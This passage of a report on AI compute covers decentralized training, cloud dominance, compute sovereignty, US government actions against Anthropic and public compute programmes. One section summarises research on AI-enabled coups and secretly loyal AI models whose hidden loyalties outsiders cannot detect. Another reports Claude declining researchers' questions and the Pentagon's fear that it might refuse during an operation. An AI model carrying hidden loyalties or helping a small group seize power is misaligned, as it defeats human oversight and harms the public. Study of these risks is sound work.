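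| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs could join. At least 70 participants joined during the run, and an average of 17 contributed to each update. As in DiLoCo, participants trained separately between updates, here for 30 steps.

To save bandwidth, participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. Each took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so they sent 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. They saved the unsent part and added it to later rounds. Communication took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing, so the GPUs computed for about 94.5% of the time.

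An open run also has to deal with participants who cheat. A program called a validator sampled contributions and tested whether each one improved the model's predictions. It also compared the improvement on the participant's assigned data with the improvement on other data, which helps expose participants who copy others' work. A blockchain-based system paid participants for useful contributions.

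The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. It scored lower than LLaMA on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not well controlled, since the models were trained on different data, and LLaMA 2 dates from 2023.

Few people can afford eight B200s. Pluralis instead divided its model into seven pipeline stages, so that a contributor's GPU had to hold only one. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that 330 computers, most of them with consumer GPUs, trained the model over 40 days. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the system routed work around those that left. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised run on H100s, and the model's loss was close to that of a centralised reference run.

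Both projects relied on central services. Covenant's participants exchanged their updates through the storage service of Cloudflare, a large internet company, and Pluralis ran the service that decided which computers could join.

The largest decentralized training runs over the internet are still tiny beside frontier runs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the largest at about a thousandth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B used compute in the same range. The largest active decentralized network had about one three-hundredth of the capacity of a frontier data centre. Compute in internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

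Epoch AI doubts that open training runs will catch up this decade, because their organisers would have to attract so many chips. The largest collaborative computing project so far is Folding@home, in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the original GPT-4 but well short of Grok 4. Bitcoin is a more encouraging precedent, since its participants have built about $30 billion worth of equipment, enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre. But they built it because they expected to be paid, and organisers of open training runs have yet to show that a shared model can earn that much.

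Scale may also reduce efficiency. Epoch AI extrapolates from small DiLoCo experiments to estimate that a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a centralised one for the same result. That is a long extrapolation from tests with eight copies of the model, and splitting the model as Pluralis does would reduce the number of copies. Even so, a group that can afford a cluster has good reason to use one. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on a cluster, after training its predecessors over the internet.

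## What follows when private firms, not states, can run frontier training?

Frontier training remains with companies that own or rent very large clusters. Critics worry about its effects on research, competition, national independence and democratic control. Others see an advantage, because a few large owners are easier to supervise than many small ones. How much a government should worry depends heavily on whether the companies fall under its laws.

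### Research outside the companies

The public sector's shrinking share of compute may limit academics' access to frontier capabilities, according to Pilz and colleagues. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions. About two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power 3 out of 5 or lower. The sample is small, and researchers who lack GPUs may have been more willing to answer.

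The same study had more encouraging results for small models. It found that four GPUs could reproduce a 1-billion-parameter model in 18 days, compared with three days on the 64 GPUs originally used. But four GPUs are far too few for a frontier model. Just 54 days of training the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 GPUs took 864,000 GPU days. Four GPUs would need almost 600 years to do the same work, even if the model fitted into their memory. Renting GPUs for that work at $2 per GPU hour would cost about $41 million. Few universities could pay that for one experiment, though many governments could.

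Much research doesn't require training a frontier model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, examine its inner workings and train it further. With closed models, researchers can pay to send questions and analyse the answers. This access is enough for much research on finished models. It helps much less with finding out why training produced a behaviour, because that often means repeating the training with one thing changed, such as a type of data. Most developers don't publish their training data.

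Rented access can also disappear. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the restrictions lasted almost three weeks. Researchers using either model in the middle of a study would have had to stop, while a downloaded model would have kept working.

### Favouring their own models

Jai Vipra and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argue in *Computational Power and AI* (2023) that cloud companies have an incentive to lock in customers and protect their dominant position. Several of these companies also develop their own models, so when chips are scarce, they have to decide whether their own jobs or their customers' jobs wait.

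A global scheduler makes it easy for its operator to favour some users over others. Meta assigns each team's priority level by hand, and a cloud company could put its own laboratory ahead of its customers in the same way. Customers with guaranteed capacity would have a contract to rely on, but others might only notice that no chips were available. Cloud companies don't publish their queues, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

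The best reply is that the companies that own the chips compete with each other. Amazon, Google and xAI all rent chips to Anthropic even though they develop competing models, and turning away such a large customer would be expensive. Small customers have some protection too, since they can choose among dozens of cloud companies. Mid-sized developers are the most exposed. They need tens of thousands of connected chips, which few companies can supply, and they have little bargaining power because they can't commit billions of dollars years ahead.

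Competition also doesn't remove the conflicts that arise when one company has several roles. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the government order of June 2026 came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on a warning from an Amazon researcher to officials. Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, shareholder and competitor. It profits from Anthropic's growth, so it probably didn't simply want to hurt a rival, and the warning may have been justified. Still, few suppliers can raise a concern about a customer's product and see the government restrict it within days.

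### What compute sovereignty means

Governments that rent AI from foreign companies depend on a strategic technology that another country could withhold. Many of them now want "compute sovereignty". *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides this vague term into three questions about a country's AI compute. The right-hand column of the table gives the kind of power that follows from each.

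| Question | What a state can do |
|---|---|
| How much AI compute is on the country's territory? | Inspect, tax or seize the data centres there |
| Which country do the data centres' owners come from? | Order its own companies to hand over data or stop serving someone, even abroad |
| Which country do the chips' vendors come from? | Block the sale of more chips, though the installed ones keep working |

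A Microsoft data centre in Germany with Nvidia chips is German by location but American by ownership and chip supplier. The German government could send inspectors, but the US government could give orders to the owner and the chip supplier.

Hawkins and colleagues examined nine public cloud companies that together held about 70% of the world market. These companies had 225 cloud regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had infrastructure for training AI. The count omits private fleets, such as Meta's, and government supercomputers, so it understates some countries' compute. But a government that wants to rent accelerators in its own country usually cannot.

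Even rich countries with their own technology industries depend on American cloud companies. Britain's intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly store secrets on Amazon's platform, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*. In it, Vili Lehdonvirta suggests that Britain could accept this reliance and try to manage it politically.

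Companies now sell products meant to reduce this dependence. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examines those of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI. These products can give a country more control over its infrastructure and data, but they often just change the form of its dependence on foreign suppliers. If a country hosts a data centre that an American company owns and equips with American chips, only the first of the table's three answers changes.

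The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that no country can supply everything it needs for AI. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries other than the United States and China aim more modestly for enough shared compute to make their dependence reversible. It argues that if they have no fallback, the companies and countries that control the compute can disregard their rules when it matters most.

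A shared reserve of this kind could keep hospitals and public offices running on an open-weight model if a foreign supplier cut them off. It would need far less compute than frontier training. But a country that relied on the most capable closed models would still lose any capabilities the open-weight model lacked.

### What the US government can do without owning the chips

The United States, where the largest owners of compute are based, can control it through law and procurement, and in an emergency could require companies to put government orders first. This is the main reply to the worry about dependence, and the June order tested it.

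On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

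Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted "trusted partners", which let Anthropic again provide Mythos 5 to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with the government, though its chief executive Sam Altman said he disliked the idea of officials choosing customers.

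The US government thus stopped a company from offering its best models, even though the government owned none of the chips they ran on. The order was crude, because it was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans. It was also legally uncertain, because the Commerce Department had never before treated access to a model as an export. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the letter was not public and the reason for it was disputed. Anthropic said other companies' models could do the same things. Outsiders therefore had little basis for judging whether the government had used its power well.

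Other countries had no such power. Their companies and public bodies lost access because of a decision in Washington, and the first exemptions went to American organisations. A government hosting an American data centre could have seized the building, but the chips would have been of limited use without the model's weights and the engineers who run it. Other governments can still set conditions for selling AI in their markets, and a few have leverage over the supply of chips. Taiwan makes most advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines needed to produce them. These powers are better suited to negotiating over months than to restoring a service that has just stopped.

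### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Procurement was less effective than export controls at changing what a company was willing to do. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the US Department of Defense had used Claude in classified systems, reportedly including in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop the terms of use restricting autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the company refused.

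On 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation excluded the company from defence contracts and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the defence department. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under one law was "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The first law requires a bad motive, but the majority in Washington read the second as applying whatever the company's intentions.

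The majority accepted the department's concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The evidence was that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would breach its terms (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not allow the government to blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing restrictions (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

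The case is still open. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. In November, the government urged the court to reject the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic remains excluded from defence work, though other parts of the federal government can still use Claude.

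The Pentagon has not got the unrestricted use of Claude it first wanted, and Anthropic has lost the defence business it wanted to keep. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars, but it still raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. A company with that many other customers and investors can afford to refuse even a very large customer.

The Pentagon also needed time to replace its frontier model supplier. In September, six months after the designation, it was still preparing to move its last classified work off Claude by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

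Switching suppliers did not free the Pentagon from all restrictions. OpenAI says its defence contracts also rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's terms may differ from the previous supplier's in wording or in who interprets them. But if all the leading developers insist on similar limits, a government that can't train its own frontier model has to negotiate over them.

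### The request to pause cryptography research

Later in the year, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked both to pause such research, and to continue it only in small teams that coordinated closely with the agency. The request followed a separate discovery, not the theoretical one Anthropic had just made public, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

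Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping with new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

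That argument is strongest if adversaries are close behind. If they are a year or more behind, a pause could give everyone time to replace the vulnerable cryptography before more weaknesses come to light. The companies expect to finish replacing it in their own systems in the first half of 2027, but many other organisations will take longer. Continued research can also help defenders by showing which systems need replacing first. Neither the companies nor the government has published an estimate of how far behind adversaries are.

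The government may have got much of what it wanted. The companies agreed to secrecy, and both sides coordinated their public statements, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026). It is unclear whether the companies also accepted the small teams. The government still relied on the companies to report the weaknesses, which an agency with its own frontier models might have found itself.

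Other governments had even less influence. The companies' statement mentions reports only to the US government. The technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so at least one close ally knew about it. Countries without such ties had to rely on what the US government and the two companies chose to make public, even though their banks and hospitals use the same cryptography.

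### Who decides what to train

In both disputes, a few executives decided how to use a technology that affects millions of people. The AI Now Institute argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AI gives technology companies and their leaders power far beyond their wealth. Voters can't remove these leaders, and some founders hold enough voting shares that other shareholders can't remove them either.

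In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a more extreme danger. They point out that anyone who wants to seize power today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and these people may refuse. If AI systems could do their work, a small group might seize power without them. The danger grows if the systems obey particular leaders, if someone secretly trains them to be loyal to one person, or if only a few people can use the most capable ones. Control over training matters most for secret loyalties, because outsiders who see only the finished model may be unable to detect them.

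Public ownership, one possible remedy, also concentrates power. Davidson and colleagues also warn about heads of state and military officials, and a government that trained its own frontier models would add them to its control of the army and police. In the dispute over Claude, an outside company was able to refuse uses it considered dangerous, and that safeguard could be lost under public ownership. Staff at a state laboratory could also object, but their employer would be the government making the request.

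President Trump has said the US government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it 5%, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel came without a board seat. A similar stake in an AI company would give the public a share of the profits but little formal say in what the company trains.

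If the government owned a stake in an AI company, it would have a financial interest in a firm it is supposed to regulate. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares this to a referee having a stake in the teams. Even the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, opposes government stakes in AI companies. He has also warned against giving a small group of AI executives too much power, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*.

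The risk of state power is a good reason not to hand all frontier training to a government, but it does not make the executives any more accountable. Either owner would be less dangerous if several independent groups had to agree before anyone could train or use the most capable models for certain purposes. Those groups could include courts, legislators, outside auditors and the company's own staff. They would need to know what the company was training, which requires supervision.

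### Supervising a few large owners

Concentration could make supervision easier. With most of the world's compute held by five companies, a regulator would have few owners to supervise. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain that compute is practical to regulate because large clusters are hard to hide, regulators can count chips and deny people access to them, and a handful of companies control key steps in making the chips.

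Fleet-wide scheduling could also help regulators. A company that puts all its training jobs in one queue has a central record of who ran each job, on how many accelerators and for how long. A regulator could ask for a list of every job above a certain size, which would be much harder to compile from hundreds of separate clusters. But the list would not show what a model was for, and the company could alter the record. For rented clusters, the record might show only that a customer had reserved the chips.

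Training across several sites makes inspections less useful, because a large job might occupy only a modest part of each data centre. Methods such as DiLoCo also reduce the traffic between sites that could otherwise reveal the job. A regulator would need the records of every site involved, which is manageable if one company owns all the sites but much harder if they belong to several companies in different countries.

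The main objection is that a few very rich companies can also influence their supervisors. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 shows how light the resulting supervision can be. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu sums up the message to the companies as "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

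The signatories of the AI accord are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI compute, have not signed. At a meeting on 3 December, the six signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. Because the companies hire the auditors and can presumably replace them, the auditors have some reason to be lenient.

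A light accord doesn't prove that the companies captured the government. President Trump opposes slowing AI development for his own reasons, including competition with China, and some of the companies' leaders have called for slowing it. His administration also imposed the June order and blacklisted Anthropic, so it was willing to act against a leading developer. But in June it acted on information from another large AI company, and in the cryptography case it learned of the problem from the developers. Supervisors who depend on the industry for information can be misled even if nobody lobbies them.

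## Can public compute match private fleets?

A government with its own frontier-scale machines would depend less on companies for research access, services and information. The table compares seven public or state-backed programmes. Sizes are in H100-equivalents, and percentages are of the 5.0 million that Google, the largest private owner, held at the end of 2025.

| Programme | Who pays | Who owns or runs the chips | Who decides on access | Running | Announced |
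|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (US) | Federal agencies, with contributions from companies | Universities, federal laboratories and companies | Reviewers of applications | 10,000 in the newest academic machine (0.2%) | No fixed size |
| Genesis Mission's new machines (US) | Energy Department and chip companies | National laboratories, with companies as partners | Energy Department, and AMD for half of one machine | 13,000 (0.3%) | 275,000 (5.5%) |
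| AI factories (EU) | EU and member states | Public computing centres | EU and host countries, by application | 25,000 in the largest (0.5%) | – |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | Private investors, with public bodies as customers | Consortia led by industry | Operators, with a share for public bodies | None | At least 1.5 million (30%) |
| AI Research Resource (UK) | Government | Universities | Government, by application | 6,300 in 2025 (0.1%) | 126,000 by 2030 (2.5%) |
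| IndiaAI Mission | Government and users | Private cloud companies | Government | 38,000 in early 2026 (0.8%) | 20,000 more |
| Stargate UAE | G42 and partners | G42, OpenAI and Oracle | The companies | First stage due in 2026 | 1.25 million (25%) |

An H100 can do about 1.98 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second (1.98 petaflops). Nvidia's Blackwell chips and AMD's MI355X reach about 5 petaflops, so each counts as 2.5 H100s. Nvidia's GH200 contains a chip of the H100's generation and counts as one. The largest entries work out as follows:

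- Solstice and Equinox, the two biggest Genesis machines: (100,000 + 10,000) × 2.5 = 275,000
- Seven gigafactories at their minimum size: (4 × 75,000 + 3 × 100,000) × 2.5 = 1.5 million
- Stargate UAE: 1 gigawatt powers roughly 500,000 Blackwell chips, and 500,000 × 2.5 = 1.25 million

The gigafactories may use faster chips, but Google's fleet is growing too. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, ten weeks of TPU shipments would equal all seven gigafactories.

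### The American programmes

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is mainly a way to share other organisations' machines. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, started it as a pilot in January 2024. Its partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026), and NSF counts more than 25 from the private sector.

*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. NSF is now making the scheme permanent and has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it. That money is for a portal, training and support, so NAIRR depends on the computing its partners choose to supply. Even if the centre spent all of it on computing, $7 million a year would rent only about 400 H100s around the clock at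 $2 an hour each. No law establishes NAIRR, although MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill to do so.

NSF does pay for some large machines. In November 2026 the University of Texas opened Horizon to early users (Yarbrough, 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). The university calls it the most powerful academic supercomputer in the country. It was planned to have about 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 10,000 H100-equivalents.

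The Energy Department has bigger plans for the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science. The programme's first new machine, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory the same month, about a year after it was announced. Lux has roughly 4,030 MI355X GPUs, according to a calculation in TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). AMD shares the cost, and the laboratory's computing facility, OLCF, runs the machine. Genesis gets half of the machine's time, and AMD and paying customers get the rest.

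Argonne National Laboratory has a new supercomputer, Tara, with 2,688 GH200 chips, according to DonanımHaber's *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*. Tara is part of a service that lets scientists use more than 50 existing AI models.

Almost all the announced capacity is in Solstice, which would be 25 times as large as Lux. In *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, the Department of Energy promised 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for Solstice and 10,000 for Equinox, with Equinox due in 2026. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page describes both as still in the early stages of development. An Nvidia executive has since said that Solstice will use the newer Vera Rubin chips, which would make it larger but suggests that the design is still changing.

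Older government machines add capacity, but not enough to match private fleets. In May 2025 the largest known public AI supercomputer was El Capitan, which the United States uses for nuclear weapons research. According to *GPU Clusters* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), it had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's Colossus. Colossus had 200,000 chips of the H100's generation, so El Capitan was equivalent to fewer than 50,000 of them.

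The Top500 list of supercomputers is a poor guide to how public and private compute compare. It ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which simulations need and AI training mostly doesn't, and many companies never submit their clusters. A Chinese state machine, LineShine, is first and ORNL's Lux is 14th, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

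### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's existing AI factories are public. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 AI factories, which help researchers and small companies use these machines. The largest has about 25,000 processors, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

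The planned gigafactories follow a different model, in which private investors will build the sites and public bodies will promise to buy computing time. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU will buy time worth at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. If they pay only the minimum, the total public commitment will be up to about a third of the equipment cost.

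The programme's headline figure is €10 billion of public money, half of it from the EU. Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is in its current budget. The other €4 billion would pay for expanding the sites and depends on a budget the EU has not yet adopted. The seven sites need about 220,000 processors in the first phase and 600,000 after expansion.

Much of the capacity could serve the companies Europe wants to depend on less. The tender lets American hyperscalers become major customers, and Open Future notes that the services they offer from a gigafactory may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions. The chips will probably be American too. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*.

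Some investors have the opposite complaint, that the public side asks for too much. Tim Höttges, head of Deutsche Telekom, says an operator would have to reserve 60% of its capacity for public institutions while the state guarantees too little use, according to taz's *Digitale Infrastruktur in Deutschland*. The operator would then pay for idle chips. Höttges is negotiating over a possible bid, so he stands to gain from better terms, but the problem is real for any investor who has to borrow against future sales.

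The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The Commission first planned to open the competition at the end of 2025 but opened it in July 2026. The deadline for larger sites moved from 12 November to 3 December and then to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). The deadline for smaller sites is now 4 February 2027 because countries needed more time to approve their budgets, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Sites have up to 18 months from signing to start operating, so even a contract signed in spring 2027 might not provide any computing until autumn 2028.

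Deutsche Telekom's private AI data centre in Munich took much less time. The company announced it in late 2025, opened it in February 2026 and sold out within months, according to TelecomTV's *DT pumps €250m into AI factory expansion*. The comparison favours the private project because it is much smaller, needing only 12 megawatts. Portugal's proposed gigafactory has government backing for a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, over 20 times as much.

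A gigafactory also doesn't have to be one large cluster. A consortium led by Telia and Nokia plans to spread its site over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. If it split 75,000 processors equally, each country would have fewer than 19,000. That split would suit customers with small jobs, but a frontier run would involve all the difficulties of training across distant regions.

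### Britain, India and Abu Dhabi

Britain's AI Research Resource is small and mostly public. The University of Bristol runs its largest machine, Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 GH200 chips. The University of Cambridge runs Dawn, which opened with 1,024 Intel GPUs, each equivalent to about 0.84 of an H100. The government pays for both and promised in January 2025 to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030, which would make it about half the size of Solstice.

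India owns few of the chips in its programme. The IndiaAI Mission signs up private cloud companies, negotiates prices and pays up to 40% of the bill for approved users. By early 2026 it offered about 38,000 accelerators. The table counts each as one H100, which is a rough conversion because some are slower and some faster. This arrangement adds capacity quickly because the companies buy and install the hardware, but they can sell it elsewhere when their contracts end.

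Stargate UAE is part of the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi described earlier. G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts, enough for about 100,000 Blackwell chips, in 2026. It is the only project in the table planned at the scale of a frontier developer's fleet, but it is also among the least public. Its chips need export licences from the US government.

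### Why one team rarely gets the whole machine

Public computing centres usually allocate time by application. Researchers describe their project, experts judge its scientific value and technical plan, and the centre gives each successful team a fixed number of hours. This system lets people without money use expensive machines, favours work that companies neglect as unprofitable, and makes it harder for one powerful user to take all the computing time. Genesis could be very selective, since it received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026).

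The same process tends to divide a machine's time into small shares. INCITE, the Energy Department's main competition for time on its leading science machines, distributes up to 60% of that time and chose 81 projects for 2025. An equal split would give each project less than three days of the year on all the machines together.

Lux shows what a large training run would displace. The 54 days of Llama 3.1 training described earlier took 20.7 million GPU hours on H100s. Lux's GPUs are 2.5 times as fast at their peak and sit eight to a server (a node), so at the same utilisation the job would need

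20.7 million / (2.5 × 8) ≈ 1.04 million node-hours

Genesis gets 1.75 million node-hours a year on Lux. One team reproducing a model from 2024 would use about 60% of them, and every other project would have to share the rest. A review panel would need a very good reason to approve that, especially since the team might fail.

Frontier developers also need computing time for work they can't specify in advance. They run many experiments, change their plans after each one and restart large jobs when something goes wrong. A team with a fixed allocation may have to apply again and wait months for the next round.

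Still, governments can back one team. India gave the start-up Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s for six months to build a language model. That is about 18 million GPU hours, almost as many as in those 54 days of Llama training. In Switzerland, public researchers used up to 4,096 GH200 chips of the national supercomputer Alps to train Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. The training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the estimate for the original GPT-4.

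A single gigafactory could go much further. Suppose one team had all 40,000 processors of a larger site's first phase for six months. With Blackwell chips, 16-bit arithmetic (at half the 8-bit speed) and 40% utilisation, it could perform

40,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ operations

This is about as much as Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Europe could therefore train a large model at one site if it were willing to make all other users wait. But if the public share of machine time equals the minimum public share of the cost, about a third, six months on the whole machine would use up almost 18 months of public time. The model would also arrive at least three years after Grok 4.

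### China's national computing network

Pooling many smaller sites might be an alternative to building one giant machine. The US Energy Department is connecting its laboratories' computers through the American Science Cloud. China's government is making a much more ambitious attempt to get data centres owned by telecoms companies, local governments and private firms to work as one national network.

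The plan, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", began in 2022. China's big cities are mostly in the east, while the west has cheaper land and plenty of wind and solar power. The government designated eight regions as computing hubs:

- **In the east:** the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong.
- **In the west and north:** Chengdu–Chongqing, Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has its large Horinger site.

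Services that need fast responses would stay near their users, while storage, data processing and some training would move west. In 2023 the government set targets of at most 20 milliseconds of delay between hubs, 5 milliseconds within a region and 1 millisecond within a city.

A whole job can be sent to another hub despite a 20-millisecond delay, but a job split between two hubs would lose 10 seconds in every step if its GPUs had to wait for 500 messages in sequence.

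The mix of chips causes further problems, as it does in Meta's fleet. Some sites use Nvidia GPUs, and others use Huawei's Ascend chips or those of smaller Chinese companies. Many sites are also too small for large training jobs, or their networks are too slow. Adding up the chips at all the sites greatly overstates what any one customer can use.

A Chinese network would be hard to run commercially because nobody has Meta's authority to stop one job in favour of another. The network would have to persuade a data-centre owner in Gansu to interrupt a paying customer's job for someone else's customer in Shanghai. It would need common prices, compensation for interrupted work and rules on who is responsible when a job fails. Owners also have reason to keep their best chips for their own customers and offer the network the rest.

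That may be one reason idle capacity has been hard to use. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. Reuters reported in July that some data centres were running at 20–30% of capacity and that officials were planning a national service to sell the surplus. Local governments had encouraged construction to attract investment, often without customers in place. None of these figures comes from a full count, and reports don't always distinguish between empty racks, unallocated chips and chips that are allocated but barely used.

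The parts of the network that work best so far resemble a marketplace more than a single cluster. National and regional platforms list available capacity and match it with buyers. China Telecom's Xirang platform can send work to the company's own sites and its partners' sites. These services mostly choose one site for a whole job. The Chinese government plans to connect public computing resources nationwide under common standards by 2028, which would make more sites available but would not let the network preempt other owners' jobs.

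There has also been some progress on splitting jobs across sites. In December 2025 the engineers behind a state-funded research network said that it had joined computing centres across 2,000 kilometres and achieved 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. This is encouraging for reserved, carefully managed connections, but it is weak evidence for how well ordinary commercial sites with mixed hardware and shared links would perform.

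### A "CERN for AI"

Some researchers and politicians want a public laboratory that would train frontier models itself. They often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, where many countries share the cost of machines that none would build alone. Such a laboratory would have its own chips, staff and goals, so it would not need to hold a competition for computing time for every experiment.

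The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published one of the more detailed proposals for public compute in January 2025. It estimated that the first three years would cost €30–35 billion, about half of what Amazon alone spent on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026. If two-thirds of the budget went on hardware at Colossus's price of $35,000 per chip, it would buy roughly 700,000 chips of the H100's generation, slightly more compute than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

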